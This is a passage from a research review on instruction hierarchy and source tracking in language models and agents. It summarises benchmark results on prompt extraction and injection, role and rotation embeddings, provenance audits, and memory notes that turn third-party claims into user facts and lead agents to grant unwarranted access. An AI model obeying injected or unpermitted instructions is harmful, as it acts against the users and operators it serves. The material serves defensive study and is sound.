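| Extraction, Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Extraction, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Access, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The model's mistakes suggested that the first training set had taught it to rely on the type of task, although it had seemed to distinguish roles. For example, it obeyed a user message that asked for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the system messages it had trained on. Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The replies stayed largely the same, whereas a model that used the roles should have switched to the other task.

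With swapped examples added to the training set, the type of task no longer predicted the role, and resistance rose on all four test sets. However, the system text still came first in every example.

To look for a second shortcut, Wang and colleagues placed harmless general sentences before the main instruction in the system message. Resistance dropped sharply, while similar sentences after the main instruction reduced it much less. In a simpler test, where the model had to say whether the user's text contained a password, the success rate fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions.

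Two further tests make it unlikely that the added sentences, which were themselves instructions, distracted the model with their content. In one, Wang and colleagues inserted tokens without meaningful content. In the other, they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, as the main instruction moved further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction, even though its words and role tag stayed the same.

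Training examples with extra text before the main instruction reduced reliance on this second shortcut too. Wang and colleagues still think that adding data would mean fixing one shortcut after another without end, because any training set contains other regularities that a model could use instead of the role. They suspect that the role markers are too weak a signal, since only a few tokens in each message mark the role. Language models also tend to give unusual attention to the first tokens of a prompt, which may make nearness to the start an especially easy rule to learn.

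### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the two messages. If the last system token has number *k*, then:

number of the first user token = *k* + 1 + *d*

In an ordinary prompt, *d* is 0. With *d* = 512, if the system message ends at position 8, the user message starts at position 521. The spacing within each message stays the same, but every user token is 512 places further from every system token. The software sets these numbers, so an author cannot create or remove the gap by typing.

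They trained Llama and Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, on the first training set with and without the gap. The model resisted these shares of attempts:

| Test set | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction, Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Extraction, Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Extraction, TensorTrust | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
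| Access, TensorTrust | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most on the third test set and slightly lowered Llama's score on the first. In models trained with the swapped examples, it also reduced the harm from text before the main instruction. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% with a gap of 512 and 98% without a gap. Training the role markers themselves, a more obvious remedy, changed the scores in the table by at most five points.

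These results support the idea that models use shortcuts when the role signal is weak. But the gap always came after the system message, so the experiment does not show that a model trained this way would recognise a system message at the end of the prompt.

### Benchmarks of conflicting instructions

Other researchers have tested finished chat models by putting incompatible instructions in different channels. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples from nine tasks, with instructions in system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool results. In one task, the system message asks for the verbs in the user's text, while the user message asks for a Spanish translation.

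Each task has three versions. One puts everything in a single user message without a conflict, another spreads the same instructions over several channels, and the third adds a conflicting instruction in a lower-ranking channel. Comparing the first two shows how much the split alone affects the score. These are the average scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Single message | Split, no conflict | Conflict |
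| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All six models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They depended heavily on how strictly each instruction was worded. On the text-generation task, models averaged 50.6 when only the higher-ranking instruction was strict and 10.4 when only the conflicting one was.

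Zhang and colleagues added an explanation of the priority order to the start of the system message, but it brought no notable gain. Llama's average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on the language tasks and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tool use. These scores don't show whether the models failed to recognise the roles or recognised them but failed to apply the priority order.

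In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested models from that period. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in English or in French. They put each constraint of a pair in the system message in turn, which made 1,200 prompts and cancelled out any general preference for, say, English. When given only one constraint, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When two constraints conflicted, the average share of replies that met only the system message's constraint ranged from 9.6% for Qwen-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

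Geng and colleagues also calculated how often the system message prevailed when a model followed exactly one of the two constraints:

priority adherence = replies that meet only the system's constraint ÷ replies that meet exactly one constraint

Because the constraints swap places, a model that ignored both role and position would score 50%. GPT-4o mini came close, at 47.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.6% and Qwen-7B 14.4%, so both clearly favoured the user's constraint.

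In a further test, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. The figures are the shares of replies in which the higher-status source prevailed, among those that met exactly one constraint:

| Model | CEO over intern | *Nature* article over blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
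| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They conclude that social standing influences models more than system and user roles do. Each figure is higher than the same model's score for the system message. But this test also swapped the constraints, so an indifferent model would again score 50%. Claude therefore followed the intern more often than the CEO, and only the majority framing clearly worked as intended on all three models.

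Newer models do much better on average, although they vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs each. The models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user over a tool result in 69.6%. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the corresponding tests without a conflict, so general incompetence explains few of the failures. Five of the models show the range:

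| Model | System over user | User over tool result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The two columns cover partly different tasks and requirements, so the channel may not explain the whole 15-point gap between the averages. Within the tool tests, the models obeyed harmless-looking changes most readily. They kept to the required format and language in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 80.3% for limits on disclosing information.

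Warning the models helped more than it had in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Average compliance in the tool tests rose from 63.4% to 76.2% when the system message explained in detail that tool results could contain untrustworthy instructions. Compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20, but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The larger average gain could be because the models are newer, or because this warning described a particular danger while Zhang and colleagues' text gave a general ranking.

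McCauley and colleagues also varied how the instruction appeared in the tool result. Formatting that imitated a message boundary lowered average compliance from 75.4% to 69.6%, but raised Grok's from 50.6% to 60.6%. Some models therefore reacted to the appearance of a boundary, although the text was still inside a tool result.

### Early text or recent text

These benchmarks cannot separate the effects of role and position, because the higher-ranking instruction usually comes first. A model that ignored role tags and obeyed the earliest text would pass most of the tests.

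The low scores of the older models therefore look inconsistent with the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. Models that give special authority to the start of the prompt should follow the system message, but many of the older models obeyed the user instead. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' models had learned from examples in which the first message always prevailed. Ordinary chat training also includes conversations in which users change their minds, so it rewards following the latest request.

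The latest message had a large effect in one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where the system message set formatting rules. The same six models averaged 79.6 when the whole conversation agreed with the rules, 59.5 when the previous turn conflicted with them, and 17.7 when the current user message also conflicted.

Recency is not the whole explanation, though. *IHDec* (2026) reports a test with the system message at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. When the model broke the hierarchy, lower-ranking messages still influenced the first token of the reply more than the system message did. This is consistent with a preference for early text, since the system message no longer came first, but also with a general preference for users' requests wherever they appear. Ye and colleagues provide separate evidence that early position matters, from internal activations that reflect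 how strongly a model identifies a text as system text.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) is a cleaner test because it varies each cue separately. It sends the same line either in its real role or as labeled text in a user message, and places it either first or last. With position held fixed, the line should prevail more often in its real role than as labeled text if the role tag matters, and equally often if only position matters.

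### Attaching the source to every token

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "refund" gets the same embedding in the company's system message and in the forum post, so the model has to infer the role from context. Role-specific embeddings vary with the role of the text, which provides a signal that doesn't depend on markers at the edges of a message.

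Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers to represent the role:

input for a token = embedding of the word + embedding of its role

The four roles are system, user, data and the model's own output. The software assigns each role according to the channel the text comes from, and the model learns an embedding for each role during fine-tuning. The author of a forum post can type "system message", but those words still get the embedding for data. The role embedding is also present on every token of a long document, so the model does not have to rely on a marker thousands of tokens away.

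Wu and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-13B resisted instructions hidden in documents when roles were shown by either special markers or role embeddings. After training without attacks, the model resisted 50.6% of the instructions with markers and 66.4% with embeddings. On a second set, with the attacks placed differently, it resisted 50.7% and 61.1%. Training on attacks raised resistance to the first set to more than 99% with either markers or embeddings. On the second set, embeddings still did better, with 90.3% resisted compared with 82.9% for markers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

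*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data and leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation adds no weights to the model, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instruction examples that contained no attacks.

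Their main test inserts an unrelated request into either the instructions or the data:

separation score = requests followed in the instructions but not in the data ÷ requests followed in the instructions

Many attack tests have a weakness: a model could resist every attack by ignoring such requests everywhere. This matched contrast avoids the problem because such a model would not earn a high separation score.

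Zverev and colleagues compared the rotation with an ordinary model that had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. The rotation raised the separation score in all six models they tested, with gains from 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B, mostly with little change in usefulness. It also lowered the average success rate of instructions hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark. The gains were uneven on another benchmark, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, whose ordinary version varied greatly between runs, but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B on one set of attacks.

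Wu and colleagues' method, the added role embedding, did not consistently improve separation in the same comparison, possibly because its signal fades inside the model. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish instructions from data at each layer, or processing step. The classifier was perfect at the input with either method. In later layers, its accuracy stayed highest with the rotation but fell to roughly the ordinary model's level with the role embedding.

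Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, address this by adding a separate role signal at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this requires about 400,000 extra weights, or 0.005% of the total. They trained the models to resist simple attacks, after which all the methods in the table below stopped nearly all attacks of that kind. The differences appeared against attacks that a program had optimised using the model's weights. These are the attackers' success rates after supervised training:

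| Model | Special markers | Role added at the input | Role added at every layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

Adding the role only at the input left the smallest model more vulnerable than markers did, but repeating it at every layer helped all three models. Other papers make the role signal more detailed. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second set of learned numbers for each role, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with special markers for five levels of authority.

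### Whether the gains support the shortcut account

If models rely on position and task type because role markers are too weak, a stronger role signal should help even without training on attacks. Zverev and colleagues' separation scores and the gains from the gap in position numbers both fit this prediction. The mixed results for role embeddings added only at the input suggest that the signal must also persist through the layers.

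The separation scores alone are not conclusive, because moving a request from the instructions to the data changes its position as well as its role. Zverev and colleagues also ran a test that kept the request's words and position fixed. They left the request in the data part and replaced only its rotated embeddings with the ordinary ones used for instructions. The model then followed the request almost twice as often. Wang and colleagues' test instead changed the position numbers and kept the role tag fixed. Together, the two tests show that a model can respond to either cue by itself, though the tests used different models and training.

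Another possible explanation for the rotation's effect is that the models find rotated requests harder to follow, whether or not they recognise them as data, because they had seen only ordinary embeddings before fine-tuning. A tester could check this by rotating the instructions instead of the data. If the separation score stayed just as high, unfamiliar embeddings could not be the reason.

The gains also don't show that the models have stopped relying on the shortcuts. A tester could check this by putting filler text before the main instruction, or by putting the data first, and seeing whether a model with role embeddings still follows the right text. Wang and colleagues suggested using their framework to assess Wu and colleagues' method.

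Even a perfect role signal would not help the support assistant choose between 30 days and 90, because the company's help page and the forum post would both be marked as data.

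## Whether agents act only on permitted sources

A ranking of channels is also too coarse for agents, because one tool call contains several decisions, and a text can have the authority to permit one but not another. Suppose the customer asks the support assistant to email her the returns form. Her request justifies sending an email. An old note in the assistant's memory with her previous address is irrelevant to that decision, but it could lead the assistant to use that address instead of her current one.

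An agent can choose the wrong recipient even when it takes the address from a trustworthy source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is reliable and the address is genuine, but it isn't the one the user asked for. In 50 such cases, a software check that looked only at where each value came from let every call through, while one that also compared the values with the user's request stopped all 50. The comparison relied on a correct list of what each user wanted, so the result doesn't show how well software can work that out.

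### An audit of single decisions

In July 2026, Liao and colleagues used 450 tasks to audit whether agents act only on permitted sources. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted the other 200 from two benchmarks, one on retail and airline service and one on function calls. Each task gives a model eight short pieces of context, such as the current request, a record from a lookup, an old memory and a note from outside, and asks for the next action. The audit covers three decisions in each task, the choice of tool and two of its arguments, for a total of 1,350.

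They labeled each piece of context separately for each decision. In one of their examples, an agent has to send a contract to Alice:

| Label | Meaning | Example for the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Has permission to settle the decision and supports the right value | The current directory entry for Alice |
| Invalid | Lacks permission and offers a different value | An old address from memory |
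| Neutral | Neither of these | The time of the request |

The old address is invalid for the recipient but neutral for the choice to send an email. These labels describe permission, not truth. An outside note with Alice's correct address would also be neutral, because it supports the right value but has no permission to set it.

Liao and colleagues' log-odds score measures how strongly a model supports the correct answer:

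score = sum, over the tokens of the correct answer, of log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. In an invented example, an address has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 80%. Using natural logarithms, its score is log 9 + log 4, or about 3.6. If an old memory lowers the first probability to 75%, the score falls to log 3 + log 4, or about 2.5, although the model would still choose the same address.

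The authority gap compares the same claim under two stated sources:

authority gap = effect of the claim marked trusted − effect of the same claim marked untrusted

For a competing claim, which supports a different value, the effect is how much it lowers the correct answer's score. A gap of zero would mean the marker made no difference. A positive gap shows that the model discounts untrusted claims, but not that it ignores them, because effects of 5 and 4 give the same gap as effects of 1 and 0.

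### What changed with the stated source

In their cleanest comparison, Liao and colleagues changed only the source marker on a competing claim already in the prompt. The authority gap averaged 1.15 across four models (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.33). An extra drop of 1.15 would lower the probability of a one-token answer from 90% to about 74%.

The models still gave untrusted claims considerable weight. A larger comparison added one claim to a prompt that already contained all the valid evidence. A competing claim lowered the score by 2.08 on average when it was trusted and by 1.10 when it was untrusted. Supporting claims had much smaller effects, raising the score by 0.45 when trusted and lowering it by 0.05 when untrusted.

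Some of the 1.10 may come from the extra text or the word "untrusted" rather than from the competing value. On Llama-3.3-70B, an untrusted claim that supported the right answer lowered its score by 1.18, almost as much as an untrusted claim that opposed it (1.24). Testing a neutral sentence with the same marker would help separate these explanations.

Liao and colleagues then let five models choose actions, and counted how often the tool or argument changed when only the marker did:

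| Model | Authority gap in the score | Changed, competing claim | Changed, supporting claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.94 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.22 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.87 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.58 | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | – | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| All models tested | 1.15 | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Among the three models with both measures, Qwen3-4B had the largest gap in its scores but changed the fewest actions, while DeepSeek had the smallest gap and changed the most. This is probably because DeepSeek's decisions were less certain to begin with. It got 20.5% of them wrong even without an added claim, compared with 3.6% for Qwen3-4B, so a claim with a small effect could more often change its choice. Testers therefore can't use the score gap to predict how often a source marker will change what an agent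 does.

When the marker on a competing claim changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. The error rate fell from 12.2% to 9.5%, but was still higher than the 6.7% error rate without any added claim.

The 1.2% may be partly noise from the change in wording, since the same change on supporting claims spoiled 1.0% of decisions and corrected 0.6%. The 4.0% is also hard to interpret, because Liao and colleagues kept the original answer as the correct one throughout. When a trusted record contradicts that answer, a model may have good reason to choose differently, so some of the "corrections" may have replaced a defensible answer.

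### When permitted evidence is missing

Valid evidence can hide the influence of invalid evidence in the same prompt. The agent may send the contract to Alice's current address because the directory entry outweighs her old address, but use the old address if a lookup fails. To test this, Liao and colleagues compared three versions of a prompt: the full version, one without a particular piece of valid evidence, and one without that piece or any of the invalid evidence.

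In a baggage task, the user currently wanted two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full prompt and four when the current request was missing. When the old preference was missing too, it answered two again. The old preference visibly affected the answer only when the current request was missing.

This pattern (right, wrong, right) appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. It shows that unpermitted text sometimes affects an action, but not that such text does more harm than good when evidence is missing. With a minimal prompt, Qwen3-4B made errors in 27.4% of cases with the invalid evidence and 27.3% without it, so the invalid evidence must have led to a right answer about as often as to a wrong one. The test also left no good option in some cases. With the user's request gone, a careful agent would ask how many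 bags she wants, but the prompt called for an answer.

The same study has an even clearer example of models acting on a source without permission. When Liao and colleagues left out one piece of valid evidence and all the invalid evidence, Qwen3-4B and Mistral had an error rate of 58.7%. The rate fell to 6.1% when the missing piece was restored, and to 7.7% when the same statement was instead presented as an external note that could not authorise the action. The models made the same choice with both versions in 96.9% of cases. A benchmark that checks only the final action would count nearly all of these choices as successes.

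An explicit rule against using external notes as evidence hardly weakened their effect on the scores. Without the rule, the external note raised the correct answer's score 97.3% as much as the permitted source did, compared with 94.5% when the rule was in place.

The action rates in the table come from prompts that included a policy stating which sources could settle a decision. Adding this policy reduced the five models' overall error rate from 14.9% to 9.5% in cases where an untrusted claim opposed the right answer. Mistral improved most, from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's error rate rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

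Even with the policy, the models did not reliably filter claims by whether they were marked as trusted. The policy also reduced errors when the competing claim was trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%, and the share of actions that depended on the marker barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.4%. But those changes in action were more useful with the policy, since marking a competing claim as untrusted lowered the error rate by 2.7 points, compared with 1.0 point without it.

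### How far the audit's results reach

The source marker was a fairly weak cue, and it was written text, not a true channel. When Liao and colleagues rewrote a competing claim as a trusted, current record, Qwen3-4B and Mistral each abandoned the reference answer in 26.4% of decisions, compared with 0.8% and 1.9% in the marker test. A model may be right to follow a current record, so the 26.4% is not an error rate. Still, the difference suggests that models respond much more to a full description of a source than to a one-line status.

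People also disagree about which evidence is permitted. Three outside annotators relabeled the evidence for 300 of the decisions and gave the same label in 67.1% of cases. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.61, and 0.63 for the simpler question of whether a piece of evidence was invalid. The main analyses used the original labels, 78.9% of which matched the annotators' consensus.

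Liao and colleagues also scored every subset of the eight pieces to find combinations with a joint effect. Combinations with invalid evidence had slightly more than their expected share of the effect when other evidence was missing, but not when the prompt was nearly complete. The result reversed when they compared invalid evidence with other pieces that competed for the same decision. This analysis therefore did not separate the effect of lacking permission from the effect of offering a rival value. Such scores also don't reveal a model's internal process.

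The tasks mix good and bad evidence by design, and most of the models are small or old, so the 5.4% rate under these stress conditions is not an estimate for agents in use.

### How memory loses a text's source

In the audit, every claim kept its source marker, but an agent with long-term memory usually writes short notes about a conversation and later reads only the notes. The support assistant might see the forum post in March, store "the return period is 90 days", and use that note to answer another customer in April. By then, it can no longer see the post, its tool tag or even its misleading heading.

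In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in August with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. They made 350 pairs of conversations by adding each of seven kinds of statement to 50 customer-service conversations. The user makes the statement in one version, while in the other it comes from a tool result or the assistant and the user never adopts it.

In one pair, a user asks about a cancellation policy. Either she mentions that her home city is Asterhaven, an invented place, or a third-party report inside the tool result does. Later, the agent has to enter her home city in a form. The agent may use the value if she gave it herself, but needs her approval if it came only from the report. The note "The user's home city is Asterhaven" is the same in both cases, so an agent that reads it later can't tell which rule applies.

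Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with each of seven memory-writing prompts, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. They counted an upgrade when a note presented a statement the user had not adopted as the user's own fact, preference or decision, or as something similarly firm. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the exception, GPT-5.5 with one of the prompts stored none of the unadopted statements.

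On average, 17.8% of the unadopted statements became upgrades and 8.2% kept their source or another suitable limit. The models left out the remaining 74.0%. These are the averages over the seven prompts:

| Model that writes the notes | Stored the statement | Upgraded it | Upgrades as a share of stored statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
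| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |

The GPT models had low upgrade rates mostly because they left statements out. When they stored a statement, they upgraded it nearly half the time.

The source affected which statements the models stored. They kept 61.5% of the statements that came from the user, but only 26.0% of the same statements when they came from elsewhere. The notes they wrote often didn't preserve this distinction, though how often depended on the type of statement. Third-party reports about the user became plain facts in 39.1% of cases, while outside suggestions became the user's preferences in only 3.3%.

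Zhan and colleagues then marked the key statement and told the models to store it. The upgrade rate rose to 55.8%, because far fewer statements were missing from the notes. When they also told the models to preserve who said what and how certain it was, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models stored nearly as many statements. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently preserve the source when asked, since its rate fell from 56.3% to 0.6%. The conclusion fits GPT-5.4 mini better, because it still upgraded 29.7% with the added instruction.

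Notes also lose qualifiers other than source. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) found that models often shortened "is working" to "works", and that GLM-5.2 then acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes.

### Whether agents act on such notes

Zhan and colleagues tested whether lost sources lead to unpermitted actions by giving the seven models a ready-made note and the later task. The table shows how often the agent made the exact tool call with the remembered value. A good system would have a low rate in the middle column and a high rate in the right column.

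| Note in memory | Acted when the source did not permit it | Acted when the source permitted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Plain statement, general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Plain statement, permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source named in the sentence, permission label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With a plain statement, the note and the task were the same in both versions, so the nearly equal rates follow from the design. They confirm that the agents could not recover the source, but the 50.3% depends on how readily the models complete such tasks. The general warning only made the agents less active, which resembles Zhu's finding that a general warning had less effect than an explicit boundary.

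Naming the source in the sentence had a surprisingly small effect. The agents still acted on 40.5% of notes such as "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven." Permission labels worked much better, but the prompts with labels also explained what each label allowed, while the prompts that named the source in a sentence had no such rules. A fairer test would name the source in a sentence, leave out the labels, and add a rule that agents can't act on third-party reports without the user's approval. Without this test, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the labels rather than the explanation.

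*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, June 2026) suggests another reason why the named source had so little effect. Agents had to grant or refuse an employee's access requests, using a memory that wrongly called her an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, five models granted 81% of requests, which was every request an administrator could make. When it attributed the claim to a user, four of the models still granted 79% to 81%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 granted only 47%. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement, although it signals hearsay. A phrase like "a third-party report says" may work the same way.

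Kwon concludes that agents follow the confidence of the wording and not the source. The results support the claim about wording better than the claim about the source. The flat statement already produced the highest possible rate, so attributing it to an official system could not have raised the rate. An official source might still have made a difference to a hedged claim.

Agents can also wrongly grant requests when the memory is honest but out of date. In another of Kwon's tests, the employee really had been an administrator, but the conversation in memory never mentioned that she had lost the role. Two commercial memory products stored the old role as fact, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted 69% of the requests with one and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the model wrongly granted none. With access to a correct directory, the three models tested made the right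 decision every time. Without the directory, an instruction to distrust the memory led all five models to pass every request to a human, even when the memory was right.

### Storing the source with the note

Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message in the original conversation that each note came from, and ordinary software labeled the note by that message's role. A user message gave full permission, while a tool result gave none without the user's approval.

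Without labels, the system made the prohibited call in 59 of 350 cases, or 16.9%. With labels, it made none, and the task success rate hardly changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. On the 70 pairs that Zhan and colleagues had kept out of model selection, prohibited calls fell from 14.3% to 0.0%, and success stayed at 28.6%. The 350 cases come from only 50 conversations, so the 95% interval for the true rate of prohibited calls with labels reaches 7.1%. Zhan and colleagues also ran each case only once.

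Success remained low partly because Gemini had stored the user's own statement in only 256 of 350 cases, so the other 94 had no note of it to label. Qwen judged origin well but imperfectly, giving 26 of 4,453 notes more permission than they should have had.

The role-based rule would wrongly give full permission to a stranger's email that a user pastes in, and none to a reliable booking system, because the system is a tool. Still, the design keeps provenance where the wording of a note can't change it. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) store evidence separately from the claims it supports, and report better answers to factual questions, especially those that depend on tracking sources.

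### Labels compared with exclusion

A label works only if the model acts on it. Alternatively, software can remove unpermitted records before the model sees them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, October 2026) compared the two approaches in a pilot with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model.

The researchers wrote 32 yes-or-no cases about whether someone had authorised a registration, whether they had allowed a disclosure, who had said something, and when an event had happened. Each case contained an original record and zero, one or five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted it. The prompt showed the records as plain text, showed them with source labels, or left out everything labelled as an assistant's summary. In all three versions, the model's instructions gave priority to original statements and event records.

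Alpay and Alpay asked each question twice, once with "yes" as option A and once with "yes" as option B. This gave 576 trials in total, with 64 answers for each row of the table. The last three columns, calculated from their totals, sort each row's 32 cases by whether the model gave the same answer in both orders.

| Records | Copies of the false summary | Correct answers | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Answer depended on the order |
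| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 0 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Plain text | 1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Plain text | 5 | 28 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Labeled | 0 | 45 | 13 | 0 | 19 |
| Labeled | 1 | 34 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Labeled | 5 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Summaries excluded | 0, 1 or 5 | 45 | 13 | 0 | 19 |

With labels, five copies of the summary reduced correct answers from 45 to 32 out of 64, which is what guessing would give. Twenty-one answers changed, 17 of them from right to wrong. The labels identified every copy as derived from the original record, so the copies added no evidence. Schuster and colleagues found that larger models responded similarly to repeated tables.

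The results are weak evidence about labels in general, because the model often chose an option by its letter rather than its content. In most rows, its choice depended on the order of the options in more than half of the cases. Zhan and colleagues tested far more capable models and found that labels with an explanation worked well, though GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1% of the unpermitted notes when these had a label but no explanation.

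The software removed every summary, so the prompt was the same with zero, one or five copies, and the answers had to be the same too. The constant 45 in the last row therefore isn't evidence that the model resisted anything. Removing the summaries guarantees this result whatever the model's ability, but only if the labels are correct, which the pilot assumed, and the removed text has no other influence. The summaries could still affect the answer if a search program used them to choose which other records to show, or if the model had been trained on them.

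Exclusion can also remove something the agent needs. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents no memory at all, the agents made no prohibited calls but completed none of the tasks. Removing only records from unpermitted sources would do less harm, but the agent could no longer ask the user whether an unconfirmed home city is right. A check on the finished tool call, like the one by Ameur and colleagues, avoids this problem because the model can still read a record that the software won't let it use for a protected argument. The support assistant could then tell the customer that a forum post gives 90 days, but could not enter that period in a refund order.

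## What internal activations show about perceived source

If the support assistant starts a refund because the forum post asks for one, it may have mistaken the request for the customer's, or it may have identified it as retrieved text and acted on it anyway. A clearer role marker could prevent the mix-up, but it would not help a model that already identifies the channel correctly. Ye and colleagues argue that outputs can't distinguish these explanations, so they measured the model's internal activations.

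### How a probe reads a role

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. Each layer updates a token's activations using those of earlier tokens, so the activations for the word "refund" depend on the text before it, including any role tag.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts a property of the text. Researchers fit the probe to examples for which they already know the answer, and leave the language model itself unchanged. To predict a role, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It does this with different weights for each role, then turns the totals into probabilities:

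probability of a role = e^(total for that role) ÷ sum of e^(total) over all roles

In an invented example, the totals are 2 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for system. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The choice of training text matters because a probe trained on ordinary conversations could succeed by recognising style without detecting any effect of the tags. In those conversations, text in user tags usually reads like a question or a request, and text in reasoning tags reads like analysis.

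Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could only learn to tell them apart by the effects of the tags. The researchers also left the tags' own tokens out of the training data, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the activations of the words inside it. In some models' formats, the assistant's reply comes after its reasoning and so starts later in the prompt. The researchers therefore added filler to the other versions so that the probe could not use position to identify the role.

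A role score is the probability that the probe gives to a role, based on a token's activations. For example:

reasoning score of a token = probability of the reasoning role, given the token's activations

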